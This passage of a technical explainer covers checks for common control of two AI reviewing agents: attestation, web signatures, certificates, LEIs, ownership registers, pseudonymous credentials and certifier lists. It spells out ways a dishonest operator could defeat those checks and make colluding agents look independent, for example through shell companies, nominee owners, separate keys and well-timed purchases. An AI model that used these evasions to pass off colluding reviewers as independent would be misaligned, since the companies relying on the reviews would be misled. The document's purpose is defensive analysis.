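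| Hosting service | Who vouches for the machine |
|---|---|
| Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | Amazon, in the attestation report itself |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, through a separate chain of certificates |
| Google Cloud's standard protected machines | Nobody, though Google was reportedly working on it |
| OVH and OpenMetal | Nobody |
| Phala Cloud | Human witnesses, in an early scheme |

Amazon's report is the simplest to check, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's processors do, so a customer has to trust Amazon completely. In Microsoft's evidence, the main Intel measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software that runs beneath the customer's program, and outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches the source code Microsoft has published.

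Rezabek and colleagues propose combining the processor's report with one from a second chip in the same computer, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records the software the computer loads at startup. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and Intel certifies the processor. Some measurements should match in both reports, so a checker can compare them to detect an operator who combines a genuine cloud TPM report with a processor report from another machine. The researchers built a working version on Intel servers in Google's cloud.

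Their scheme makes the data centre a neutral third party. They assume that no cloud provider would attack its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This assumption is plausible when an ordinary customer wrote the package, but less so when the cloud provider wrote it or has a large stake in the firm that did.

An alliance also called Proof of Cloud uses human witnesses to verify that a particular provider controls a particular machine. They have to check every processor individually, so a large data centre would be hard to cover. The alliance has planned a level based on TPM reports and another with continuous monitoring, but neither was in use when the Ritual author wrote.

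Intel is developing a more general method. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A relying party can check that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation report. Any hosting company could issue these statements, so customers would not be limited to the few large clouds. The first version of Intel's tool only extracts the identifiers, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum.

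If the company required such statements, it could rule out an author who keeps both servers in his office. But he could instead rent one machine from Amazon and another from Microsoft. Each provider would truthfully vouch for its own machine, and neither statement would name him, because the hosting company owns the machine he rents. An ownership statement would name X's operator only if the operator owned the machine, and then the operator would also be in a position to tamper with it.

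## Certificates and ownership records that name the operator

If the company can't tell from the machines who runs X and Y, it can look for records of the people who do. For X, it would find the certificate for the agent's key, identify the firm named there, look up the firm's owners, and check whether any of them can give the firm orders. It would then do the same for Y and see whether both searches lead to the same person. Different bodies check each link in this chain, and they check the links near the key far more often than those near the owner.

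### From a key to a web address

Websites have a similar problem with automated visitors, which can claim to belong to anyone. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol for the IETF's work on web bot authentication (Web Bot Auth). An agent signs each request and includes the web address where its provider lists its public keys. The site fetches the list and uses the matching key to check the signature. It can reuse the list until it goes out of date.

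A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key listed at that address. According to Meunier and Major, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". An agent can also abandon one address and set up another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. The package's author would need two domain names, which cost perhaps $10 a year each.

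The key lists can sometimes reveal a connection. If X and Y give the same address, whoever controls it has vouched for both keys. Two domains may also list the same key. A shared key alone proves little, since anyone can copy a public key, but the draft recommends that each server sign its list with every key on it, and each signature also covers the domain name. If both domains supply a signature from the shared key, someone with the private key has vouched for both. The author can avoid this by using different keys.

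The company would also have to make sure that the signature covers the review. The draft requires the signature to cover only the name of the receiving site, so X would have to add a hash of the message's contents, which is optional.

Google is testing the protocol on some of its agents. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some Google-Agent requests are signed, and it advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well. The specification is still a draft, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027. Even a finished standard might not cover the company's case, because the working group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, puts interfaces between agents outside its scope.

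### From a web address to a firm

X's operator can get a certificate for the website where it lists X's key. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certifiers and browser makers, sets the minimum checks. Its *About the Baseline Requirements* distinguishes certificates that name only a domain from those that also name an organisation or an individual.

For a domain certificate, the certifier typically gives the applicant a random value to put in a file on the website or in the domain's settings, then looks for it there. An attacker might fool the certifier by diverting internet traffic near the certifier's computers. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* therefore require certifiers to repeat most such checks from at least four other places, 500 kilometres or more apart, and from at least five as of 15 December 2026. These checks establish only that the applicant controls the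 domain. The rules also count the applicant's parent, subsidiaries and affiliates as the applicant, so a firm can get a certificate for a domain that its sister company controls.

For an organisation certificate, the certifier must also verify the firm's name and address. It can use a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit, or a letter from someone such as an accountant or lawyer. It then contacts the firm through a reliable channel to confirm that the firm requested the certificate. An individual applicant must supply a copy of a government photo ID, which the certifier inspects for tampering. These checks don't include asking who owns the firm.

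The information may also be old. Since March 2026, a certifier can reuse its identity checks on a firm for 398 days, and a new certificate can last up to 200 days. On the last day of such a certificate, the check may be

398 + 200 = 598 days

old, or nearly 20 months. The forum is tightening the limit for domain checks, from 200 days now to 10 in March 2029, but its schedule leaves the limit for identity checks at 398.

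The author can register a genuine second company, which is easier than trying to fool the certifier with forged company documents. In many places registration costs a few hundred dollars or less, and the certifier will correctly confirm that the company exists. The malicious package in the earlier example was worth $5,000 to him, so the cost won't stop him.

An organisation certificate gives the company a name to look up elsewhere. The search may show that reviewers who aren't hiding a connection share an address or a parent company, and the company can then ask for a different reviewer.

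### The Legal Entity Identifier

Firms in different countries can have the same name, and one firm can trade under several. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity. Financial regulators promoted it after the 2008 crisis, when banks had trouble working out which companies belonged to which group. The GLEIF foundation oversees the system, and the firms it accredits issue the codes. Anyone can search the records for free.

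The issuer of a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) compares the firm's details with an official register or other documents, and repeats the check when the firm renews its LEI each year. An LEI usually costs less than $100 a year. Around three million entities have one, mostly because they trade in financial markets, so a small reviewing firm may never have needed one. Many firms also let their LEIs lapse.

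Unlike a website certificate, an LEI record can list the firm's direct and ultimate parents. These terms come from accounting, where a parent company usually prepares consolidated accounts that combine its own figures with those of the firms it controls. The direct parent of X's operator is the nearest company that does this for it, and the ultimate parent is the one at the top of the group. The record also shows whether the issuer found documents to support the relationship or had only the firm's word.

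If two subsidiaries of one parent run X and Y, and both records are complete, the company's agent can compare their ultimate parents in seconds. This works even when the parent has ten equal owners, a case that beneficial-ownership records could miss.

LEI records don't identify a common owner who is a person. A record may state that natural persons control the firm, but it won't name them. If the package's author personally owns both reviewing firms, each record will correctly show no corporate parent, and the company won't learn from them that the firms share an owner.

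The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a digital credential that lets a firm prove that an LEI is its own. GLEIF authorises issuers, who check that the firm's LEI is current and verify the identities of the firm's representatives, partly in a live session. People in particular roles at the firm can then receive credentials too, and one of them could sign a statement that X's key belongs to the firm. The company's agent could check the chain of signatures back to GLEIF. An impostor would find this hard to fake, but the author could honestly complete the same process for each of his two firms.

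### Schemes designed for agents

Most of these records predate AI agents. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, argues that existing identity systems authenticate software and devices but don't connect an agent to the person who authorised it. An agent may move between platforms or start copies of itself without leaving a record of that person.

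The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) includes reports from members of its drafting group that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in to email and document systems with the partners' own credentials. The logs then show a partner reading files that an agent actually read. The response recommends giving each agent its own credential, with a verifiable link to the agent's software and to the person or organisation it acts for.

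Such a link would help the company if it trusts the credential's issuer. The OpenID Foundation's group finds that agent systems often rely on manually compiled lists of approved keys and unsigned descriptions of the parties' identities. It suggests using signed descriptions that can be traced to an authority the relying party has chosen, and refusing a credential if any step of that check fails.

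*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry that ties an agent's identity to a security chip, smart card or similar device with a key certified by the device's manufacturer. Each device can support only one identity per namespace, a separately run section of the registry. Drake argues that large-scale fraud would become uneconomic because an attacker would need a new device for every identity. To register a pair of reviewers, the author needs two devices, and a suitable smart card costs about $50.

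In Drake's design, human operators are "accommodated but not required", so the registry may not hold an operator's name. The shared global namespace was not yet running when Drake published the draft in May 2026. Until it is, any organisation with a domain name can issue identities in its own namespace. The author has a domain name and could do this too, so the company would still have to decide which issuers to trust.

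Decentralised schemes try to avoid depending on a registrar. Anyone can create a decentralised identifier from a public key, and whoever holds the private key controls it. The framework that Ramil and colleagues propose adds a delegation layer, which ties an agent's actions to a human for a limited time. The human proves who they are with an existing method, such as an ordinary login or another decentralised identifier. Another identifier only links one key to a second, and one person can create both. If an issuer has checked the person's passport, the evidence is better, but it depends on the issuer.

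| Credential | What somebody verifies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain certificate | The applicant controls a web domain | In everyday use |
| Organisation certificate | The firm exists at an address and asked for the certificate | In everyday use |
| Web Bot Auth signature | The sender holds a key listed at a web address | Draft, in experimental use |
| vLEI | The firm has a current LEI and certain people may act for it | In limited use |
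| Drake's registry | The agent can use a particular security device | Draft, with no shared registry in May |
| Ramil and colleagues' framework | The sender holds a key, and a human has delegated authority to it | Research proposal |

A certifier could meet all the requirements in this table without finding out who gives an operator its orders.

### Who owns the firm

In the United States, the company will rarely be able to look up the owners, because state registers often don't list them. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN from January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

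The 2025 rule kept the duty for companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state, though they don't have to name owners who are US persons. The reports are not public. Government agencies, and banks with the customer's consent, can use them for certain purposes. The files that banks keep on their customers' owners are also confidential. If X's operator is an American firm, the company can ask that firm for a list of its owners but has no federal register to check the list against.

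The European Union requires each member country to keep a central register of beneficial owners. A 2018 directive opened the registers to the public. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access because it seriously interfered with privacy and the protection of personal data. A 2024 directive now gives access to people with a legitimate interest, and member countries had until 10 July 2026 to put the access rules into national law.

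Journalists and campaign groups who work on money laundering can qualify for access, as can someone who is about to do business with a firm and wants to rule out a link to money laundering. The company is about to do business with X's operator, but a registrar might refuse its request because the company wants to know whether X and Y are independent, not whether there is a link to money laundering. A bank or another firm with anti-money-laundering duties has a better claim to access, but only to carry out those duties.

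The United Kingdom, now outside the EU, still publishes its register for free. If both operators are British firms, the company can look up the people with significant control of each. The usual threshold there is also around 25 percent, so a person with a smaller stake may not appear.

### A stake of 24 percent

Suppose the package's author owns 60 percent of Northgate Holdings, which owns 40 percent of Example Reviews Ltd, X's operator. Multiplying the two stakes gives

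0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

If both companies paid out all their profits, the author would receive 24 percent of what Example Reviews earned. That is below 25 percent, so he would not be a beneficial owner under a rule that only multiplies stakes.

He has more influence than this figure suggests. With 60 percent of Northgate, he can normally outvote its other shareholders and choose its directors, who cast all of Northgate's votes in Example Reviews. He therefore directs 40 percent of the votes in that company.

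Whether 40 percent is enough to control the firm depends on who holds the rest. If one other investor holds 60 percent, that investor can outvote him every time. If the 60 percent is spread among hundreds of small shareholders and only half of those shares vote, the author directs 40 votes out of every 70 cast, or 57 percent. More generally, if a share t of the other votes turns up and all of them oppose him, he wins when

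0.40 > 0.60 × t

which means whenever turnout among the others is below two thirds. Multiplication gives 24 percent in all these cases, whether he runs the firm or has no chance of running it.

Now suppose he has the same arrangement for Y. He owns 60 percent of Southgate Holdings, which owns 40 percent of Second Look Ltd, and small shareholders own the rest.

| Record | What it would show for the two firms |
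|---|---|
| American bank's file, if the bank only multiplies stakes | Two different managers |
| EU register, under the new regulation | The author, twice |
| LEI records | No parents, unless the holding companies consolidate the firms' accounts |
| Each firm's own shareholder list | Northgate for one, Southgate for the other |

The EU regulation covers him under its rule for chains of companies, because Northgate's direct stake of 40 percent is well above the threshold. The regulation applies from July 2027, and until then national law determines whether he is covered. The LEI records depend on the accountants, who might decide that 40 percent amounts to control when the remaining shares are spread among many holders.

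The shareholder lists show two names with no apparent connection until someone also obtains the lists for Northgate and Southgate. A certifier that wants to find who is in control should therefore ask for the whole ownership chain and add up the votes each person can direct. Multiplying the percentages gives each person's share of the profits instead.

### Nominees and later changes

The author can secure a majority of the votes without appearing in any more records. Suppose a friend buys 11 percent of Example Reviews from the small shareholders and agrees to vote as the author wishes. The author now directs 40 + 11 = 51 percent of the votes and wins whatever the turnout. The friend's 11 percent is too small to appear in a register with a 25 percent threshold, and a certifier who found it would see only a small investor with no obvious link to Northgate.

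The friend might also hold all the shares in Second Look as a nominee. Legally the author may be the true owner, so a register entry naming the friend would be false, but the registrar sees only the papers the two men filed. The new EU regulation will require nominee shareholders and directors to disclose whom they act for. A professional nominee will probably comply to protect their licence, but a friend who has agreed to hide the arrangement might not, thinking that nobody will find out.

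A certifier can investigate further by asking who paid for the shares, who receives the dividends and who can dismiss the manager. Bank statements are harder to fake than a declaration. Warning signs like those on OFAC's list may justify this closer look, but it takes skilled people hours or days, so few reviewers will do it for a single package.

Even an accurate record goes out of date. If the author increases his stake in Northgate from 60 to 62.5 percent, his indirect stake in Example Reviews reaches exactly 25 percent. He could also buy Second Look in March, after a certifier has correctly found in January that different people own the two firms. Second Look's certificate would remain valid, and its LEI might not come up for renewal until the following January.

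Under the new EU regulation, firms will have 28 days to report a change of beneficial owner. The author could buy Second Look, have Y approve his package the next day, and still have almost four weeks to report the purchase. The company should ask for the date of the last ownership check. For an important review, it may also want a new check and a signed statement that nothing has changed since.

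A search of ownership records that finds no connection is still some evidence of independence. Suppose the company initially estimates a 10 percent chance that one operator controls both agents, and the search would expose 40 percent of such pairs and miss the other 60 percent. Finding no connection then multiplies the odds of independence by 1 ÷ 0.6, from 9:1 to 15:1, which leaves about a 6 percent chance of common control. Most of the pairs exposed this way will belong to honest subsidiaries and careless owners, so the search reduces the risk much less if the company is mainly worried about an operator who carefully hides the connection.

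This calculation applies only if the owners' names are on record. If the company finds no connection because an American firm never had to report its owners, the odds are still 9:1. The company's agent should therefore treat "different owners" and "owners unknown" as separate results. A program that only looks for a matching name would pass both.

### Whether operators should have to give their names

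Naming operators can compromise their privacy. The Court of Justice objected to public registers because anyone could use them to learn about an owner's finances. Beyer, who wants a firmer link between agents and people, also warns against global identifiers that would let others track a person from one setting to another. Meunier and Major's draft forbids tying a signing key to a specific person and recommends that keys represent a company, a role or an automated service.

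Many websites, such as those that only want to avoid overload, don't need to know who owns each visitor. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025) distinguishes identifying an agent's provider from proving a single attribute, such as the right to make a certain number of requests. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. The company needs to know more, because an agent's right to make requests doesn't show whether the same person runs another agent.

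A rule that every reviewer must have a company and an LEI would exclude people who review software in their spare time, some of whom may be the best reviewers available. They may also have good reasons to stay anonymous, for instance if they expose malware written by criminals. The forum's rules allow certificates for individuals, but the applicant has to give a certifier a photo ID and an address, which some people will refuse to do.

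The argument for naming operators is that somebody must be answerable when a review is false. If X approves a malicious package and the company loses money, the company needs to know whom to sue for compensation, and a public key alone doesn't identify anyone. The operator's name is also the starting point for finding common control.

A name alone may not be enough to recover damages. If the author registers Second Look with no money and no employees, the company can sue it but recover nothing. A relying party that cares about compensation should also ask for insurance or a deposit. In return, it could accept an anonymous reviewer for low-risk packages.

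Privacy and liability conflict less if the operator gives its name to a certifier instead of the public. The certifier could disclose the name only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. The company can still learn whether two operators have the same controller, because certifiers can compare their records without disclosing names. Requiring operators to name themselves to a certifier seems fair for paid reviewers. It is a heavier demand on volunteers, and the company may have to choose between a better reviewer and one it can identify.

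## Certification by several bodies that distrust one another

Suppose both operators have shown one certifier their ownership records and don't want the company to see them. The company could ask the certifier whether the two firms have the same controller, but the certifier would then have to answer a query about every pair of reviewers and would learn which firms review which packages. A cryptographic method lets the agents answer the question themselves without naming a controller.

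### Comparing controllers without naming them

The method gives each controller a domain-specific pseudonym, a code that stays the same within one context but that nobody can match with the holder's codes in other contexts. For X and Y, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The certifier finds out who controls each operator and enrols each controller once. The controller receives a secret number s with the certifier's signature on it. The certifier can sign s without seeing it, so it can't trace the controller later.
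2. The company chooses a context c, such as its own name followed by the hash of the package.
3. Each agent uses a hash function to turn c into a number, H(c). It then computes H(c)^s and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number.
4. Each agent sends the result to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that it used a secret the certifier had signed.
5. The company compares the two results. If they are equal, X and Y have the same controller. If they differ, X and Y have different enrolled controllers.

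As a small example, suppose the prime is 23 and H(c) is 4. A controller whose secret is 3 computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. A controller whose secret is 5 computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. Each secret from 1 to 10 gives a different remainder, so two controllers with different secrets can't get the same code. In another context, where H(c) is 9, each controller gets a different code than before.

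| Context | Secret 3 | Secret 5 |
|---|---|---|
| H(c) = 4 | 18 | 12 |
| H(c) = 9 | 16 | 8 |

Someone who sees 18 in one place and 16 in another shouldn't be able to tell that they belong to the same controller. With a prime as small as 23, they could try all ten secrets. Real systems use numbers so large that trying them all is infeasible. The hash function also has to hide any relation between contexts. Here 9 is the remainder when 4⁸ is divided by 23, and anyone who knew that could raise 18 to the eighth power, get a remainder of 16, and link the two codes.

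Governments have used this idea on identity cards. *Domain-Specific Pseudonymous Signatures for the German Identity Card* (Bender, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2012) describes a protocol on the German card that lets a service provider recognise a returning pseudonym but prevents several providers, even malicious ones, from linking their pseudonyms. The protocol can be extended to let the holder sign messages under the pseudonym. In *Ad-Hoc-Domain Signatures* (Kluczniak, Hanzlik and Kutyłowski, 2016), the pseudonym itself acts as the public key. X could therefore sign its review under its code, and nobody could copy the code onto a different review.

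The company should check what a scheme assumes about dishonest users. *Collusion-Resistant Domain-Specific Pseudonymous Signatures* (Bringer, Chabanne and Patey, 2013) points out that the 2012 security model assumes malicious users do not collude, and proposes a scheme that doesn't need this assumption. The package's author and his friend might each hold a genuine secret. If a scheme is secure only against people acting alone, they might be able to combine their secrets and produce a code that belongs to nobody. *Domain-Specific Pseudonymous Signatures Revisited* (Kluczniak, 2016) also critically examines the earlier definitions, so a designer shouldn't choose a scheme by its name alone.

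### When different codes mean different controllers

The comparison works only if each controller has one secret, nobody lends a secret, and both agents use the same context.

The certifier is responsible for the first condition. If two subsidiaries of one parent run X and Y, the certifier has to give both subsidiaries credentials that contain the parent's secret. If it enrols them as separate controllers, the codes will differ and the company will wrongly conclude that X and Y are independent.

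A firm may also have more than one controller. Suppose Ann and Bob jointly control Example Reviews, and Bob and Carol jointly control Second Look. If each firm shows only one code, Example Reviews could show Ann's and Second Look could show Carol's, which would hide Bob's control of both. Each firm should show a code for every person who shares control of it, and the company should check for overlap.

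Lending is harder to prevent. Maram, Malvai and colleagues, who propose an identity system in *CanDID*, say there is "no technical obstacle to a user revealing private keys to a colluding party", and that people regularly sell credentials in underground markets. They would deter this mainly by giving each user only one credential, which the user will presumably not want to lose. That may work on somebody who needs the credential every week, but the author's friend, who doesn't review software, loses almost nothing by lending his secret for one package. A certifier could make lending riskier by using the same secret to protect something the friend values, such as his bank account, though the friend could still keep the secret and sign on the author's orders.

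The company can secure the third condition by choosing the context itself. If X used the context with H(c) = 4 and Y used the one with H(c) = 9, a single controller with the secret 3 would show 18 and 16, and the company would wrongly count two controllers. The company's agent should therefore send the same context to both agents and reject any proof that uses a different one.

The choice of context also determines how much privacy the reviewers have. If the company uses one context for all its reviews, it can see that the same reviewer worked for it in March and June. Putting the package's hash in the context prevents this. A company might also copy another company's context so that the two could compare their lists of reviewers. An operator's software can prevent this by refusing any context that doesn't contain the name of the company asking.

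### A second certifier

Reviewers in different countries may use different certifiers, and the company may not want to depend on just one. But if a controller can enrol with both certifier A and certifier B, the author can get the secret 3 from A and the secret 5 from B. X then shows 18, Y shows 12, and both proofs are valid. Neither certifier has made a mistake, because each enrolled him only once.

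One remedy is to require every operator to enrol with both certifiers and show a code from each. X and Y then each send two codes, and the company rejects the pair if either the A codes or the B codes match. The author now has to deceive both A and B to get a second enrolment from each. Honest operators pay for two checks, plus one more for each additional certifier.

The certifiers could instead compare their files and refuse anyone another certifier has already enrolled, but they may not want to reveal their customers to one another. In *CanDID*, a committee makes this comparison on hidden data. Its members jointly keep a table of identifiers, such as US Social Security numbers, split so that none of them can read it. When somebody applies, the members run a calculation on their separate pieces that reveals only whether the applicant's identifier is already in the table. If it isn't, the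 applicant gets a "master credential", and all their later credentials depend on it.

### Deriving the secret jointly

Certifiers don't need a table to catch repeat enrolments if every enrolment of one controller produces the same secret, because enrolling again only gives the controller a secret it already has. *SyRA* (2025) describes how several issuers can turn an existing identifier into a unique secret key, from which the holder can make one pseudonym for each context.

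The certifiers need to compute s using a key that outsiders don't have, because outsiders could reverse a plain hash of the identifier. Suppose the identifier is the registration number of the company at the top of the ownership chain. Registration numbers are public, and a country may have a few million of them, so anyone with a laptop could hash them all in a few minutes and find the company whose code matched X's. No certifier should hold the whole key, or that certifier could do the same.

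A simplified version of the calculation shows how certifiers can share a key. It uses the same prime, 23, and assumes that the controller's identifier hashes to 3. Certifiers A, B and C hold the key shares 2, 3 and 5. Each checks the ownership records, raises 3 to the power of its own share, divides the result by 23, and privately sends the remainder to the applicant.

- A sends 3² = 9.
- B sends 3³ = 27, which leaves 4.
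- C sends 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13.

The applicant multiplies the answers to get 9 × 4 × 13 = 468, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. This is also the remainder of 3¹⁰, where 10 is the sum of the shares, although nobody ever added the shares together. The applicant's software hashes the 8 to get s. If the author enrols X's operator in May and Y's operator in August, and the certifiers trace both firms to him, he gets 8 both times.

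Each certifier must also prove that it used its usual share. If C secretly used 4 instead of 5 for the author's second enrolment, the product would leave 18, giving him a second secret. With the proof, one corrupt certifier can refuse to help but can't change the result.

The certifiers can also split the key so that any two of the three can use it, with the same result whichever two take part. Enrolment can then continue when one certifier is offline. But two dishonest certifiers can then compute the secret of any company whose number they know, identify its codes, and enrol controllers who don't exist. docs.rs' *syra 0.3.0* documents a software library that implements *SyRA*, including this kind of shared issuing.

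If the certifiers change the key by creating new shares that add up to a different total, every controller gets a new secret. The author could then pass as two controllers by using an old secret for X and a new one for Y. The certifiers can avoid this by replacing the shares without changing the total, for example when a certifier leaves. If they have to change the total, the company should refuse to compare codes made under different keys.

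Choosing the identifier is harder than the arithmetic. Both systems were designed for people. Maram and colleagues suggest a different identifier for each population, such as Social Security numbers in the United States and Aadhaar numbers in India, so someone with both might get two secrets. They could match people by name and address, but say this takes so much computing that they leave its practicality to future work.

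Ownership adds another difficulty because certifiers may disagree about who the controller is. In the earlier example of the 24 percent stake, A might add up the votes and name the author, while B might multiply the percentages and name the firm's manager. Because they would start from different identifiers, their answers would not combine into a valid secret. That failure is useful because it forces them to re-examine the case. They will probably need a written rule for which definition of control to apply and how far up the chain to go.

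### When certifiers make the same mistake

Suppose the company now insists on the approval of three certifiers. Each is wrong 5 percent of the time, meaning that it passes 5 percent of the pairs that are really under common control. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three are wrong together with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 percent, which is one pair in 8,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of something that misleads all three at once. The probability becomes

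0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 percent, roughly 80 times as high. The third certifier delivers its full benefit only if the common cause is much rarer than one in 8,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that from experience.

The next table starts from odds of 9 to 1 that the controllers are different, as in earlier examples. It assumes that each certifier also wrongly rejects 5 percent of independent pairs, and that those rejections are unrelated.

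| Certifiers who must all approve | All wrong, with unrelated mistakes | All wrong, with a 1% common cause | Odds of different controllers, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 144 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 651 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% | 762 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 696 to 1 |

A second certifier helps a great deal and a third helps a little. Five are slightly worse than three, because they reject more honest pairs without removing the common cause of the certifiers' mistakes. If those mistakes were unrelated, three approvals would have given odds of about 62,000 to 1 in favor of independence.

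The certifiers may all be wrong for the same reason. They may all consult one outdated company register, or buy identity checks from one supplier. One may copy another's findings to save money, or one investor may own two of them. The most serious common cause is probably a lie by the applicant. If the author's friend swears that Second Look is his and has papers to match, all three certifiers will read the same papers and may all believe him.

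Suppose one in five pairs under common control has a nominee this good. Starting again from 9 to 1, one certifier's approval raises the odds to about 36 to 1, and approval by all three raises them only to about 39 to 1. The company would do better to pay one certifier to trace where the money comes from and goes than three to read the same declaration.

### Who certifies the certifiers

The one-controller argument also applies to certifiers, since they have operators and controllers too. The company may wonder whether the author owns one of them. The company could ask a fourth body to vouch for the three, but it would then need to know who runs the fourth.

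The question is easiest to settle when X's operator and Y's operator want assurance about each other. Each names a certifier it already trusts, and they go ahead only if both certifiers approve the pair. X's operator can then be misled only if its own certifier makes a mistake, which happens 5 percent of the time in the example, whatever the other certifier does. A corrupt certifier on Y's side can block the approval but can't produce it alone. Nobody has to prove that the two certifiers are independent of each other.

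Joint derivation suits this arrangement. If each certifier holds one of two key shares and both are needed to derive a secret, a controller can't get a second secret unless both certifiers accept a false identifier. But Y's operator has to open its records to a certifier it didn't choose, and may refuse.

The arrangement doesn't protect the company if the author runs both agents, because he can name two certifiers that he also runs. The company has to choose at least one certifier itself.

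### Keeping a list of acceptable certifiers

The company can write its own list of certifiers and note which ones it believes have separate owners. It may be wrong about some of them, but the author can't add a name to the list. Web browser makers have kept similar lists for years to decide which public log operators count as separate.

Certificate Transparency is a system for exposing website certificates that should never have been issued. A certifier sends each certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate. Browsers reject certificates that don't have enough timestamps. A dishonest log operator could sign a timestamp and then hide the certificate, so browsers require timestamps from more than one operator.

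Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate with built-in timestamps needs them from two logs if it lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two of the timestamps must come from distinct operators "as recognized by Chrome", which means operators with separate entries in a list that Google publishes.

An operator gets a separate entry by declaring that it is independent. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* treats a new operator's application as an assertion that it is organisationally independent of all existing operators, and the operator must tell Google as soon as possible if that changes. Google then monitors the log before accepting it. The monitoring described in the policy covers technical behaviour, such as whether the log stays available and shows everyone the same contents. Apple's own log programme also forbids logs from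 showing conflicting versions, but the items it asks applicants to send do not include a declaration of independence.

A stranger's declaration is weak evidence, as the author's willingness to sign two of them shows. It may be adequate here because there are few log operators and Google can remove a log for any reason. Chrome also has other ways to catch a bad log. Until April 2022, it required at least one timestamp from a log run by Google. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that Google dropped this rule after Chrome began auditing timestamps, which gives some protection wherever a certificate has been logged.

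Under Google's rules, Chrome attributes each timestamp to whoever operated the log when it issued the timestamp, so selling the log doesn't invalidate older certificates. The company could treat reviews the same way and ask who controlled Y on the day of the review. However, the log writes its own timestamps, so a buyer who gets its key could in principle backdate one to before the sale, though an audit might expose this.

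Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered a stricter definition some years earlier. *Log diversity requirements for Mozilla* (Markham, 2016) opened a public discussion of how to stop two logs from colluding or being coerced together. The participants ran into most of the problems that the company has with X and Y.

- Ryan Sleevi asked about three logs run by different legal entities on Amazon's cloud. Somebody who broke into Amazon, or could legally compel it, might be able to use all three keys.
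- Markham suggested that each operator list the countries whose governments could force it to hand over its key. A log with a French head office and a Spanish data centre would list both. The browser would reject a set of logs if one country appeared on every list. Sleevi doubted that a company could name every jurisdiction it was subject to.
- Andrew Ayer proposed a list of approved pairs of operators, which Mozilla would extend after a public discussion of each new pair. Markham objected that there would be too many pairs. He preferred to publish a belief that certain logs had one owner and let the owners challenge it.
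- Matt Palmer thought the whole effort hopeless because of the "practical impossibility of cataloguing the webs of control and influence". Markham was less pessimistic.

Palmer's example was the merger of two certifiers, WoSign and StartCom. Several people had traced the change of control only after other problems drew attention to it. He asked how Mozilla would notice a less conspicuous purchase before the new owner could misuse both logs, and nobody in Markham's discussion had an answer.

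Markham's country lists would work for certifiers too. Each certifier could declare its owners, the registers it consults, its supplier of identity checks and its hosting provider. The company's agent could then refuse any set of certifiers that all declare the same owner, register, supplier or host. Ayer's pairs are manageable while the list is short, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five certifiers to 190 with 20.

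Most relying parties will not do this work themselves. Mozilla recognises the logs on the list kept for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, as Wilson (2025) clarified in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*. A mistake in that list about who runs a log could therefore affect users of both Firefox and Chrome. DeBlasio (2026), in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, told developers that they may not rely on Chrome's lists without Google's explicit permission, because their applications can break when Google changes the lists. If companies that use reviewing agents all copied one list of certifiers, a mistake by its keeper could affect all of them, which is the kind of risk they had hoped to avoid by using several certifiers.

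### Public logs and their witnesses

A company can also make dishonest certifiers easier to catch. If each certifier had to record every enrolment in a public log, the company could refuse credentials that weren't in it, and a certifier couldn't secretly make one for the author. Outsiders could also search the entries for firms with a shared owner, if the entries were detailed enough.

The keeper of the log might show the company one version and everyone else another. Witnesses are meant to prevent this by checking that each new version of the log extends the one they saw before, then countersigning it. *The Agent Record*, the draft with a permanent log for each agent, calls witness independence "the system's security parameter". A keeper who runs all the witnesses can have them countersign any version.

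The draft has several rules to keep witnesses from giving false reassurance. A witness's first countersignature doesn't earn the "witnessed" rating, because the witness has no earlier version to compare with. Software must treat a witness's refusal to sign as evidence against the log. A refusal repeats the same values as a countersignature, so badly written software could count it as support. A witness that changes its key should sign the change with both the old key and the new one. Otherwise, whoever maintains the directory of witnesses could substitute a key of their own.

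The draft doesn't certify that a witness is independent. Under *The Agent Record*, entries in a registry's directory of witnesses are "pointers, not endorsements", and the highest rating requires a countersignature from a witness whose key the relying party chose beforehand, so the company still needs its own list of witnesses. But a witness has a much simpler job than a certifier. It compares two versions of a log and doesn't have to judge who controls a firm, so the company may find it easier to name a few bodies that can do this honestly. However, these witnesses would still countersign a false entry that named the friend as Second Look's owner.

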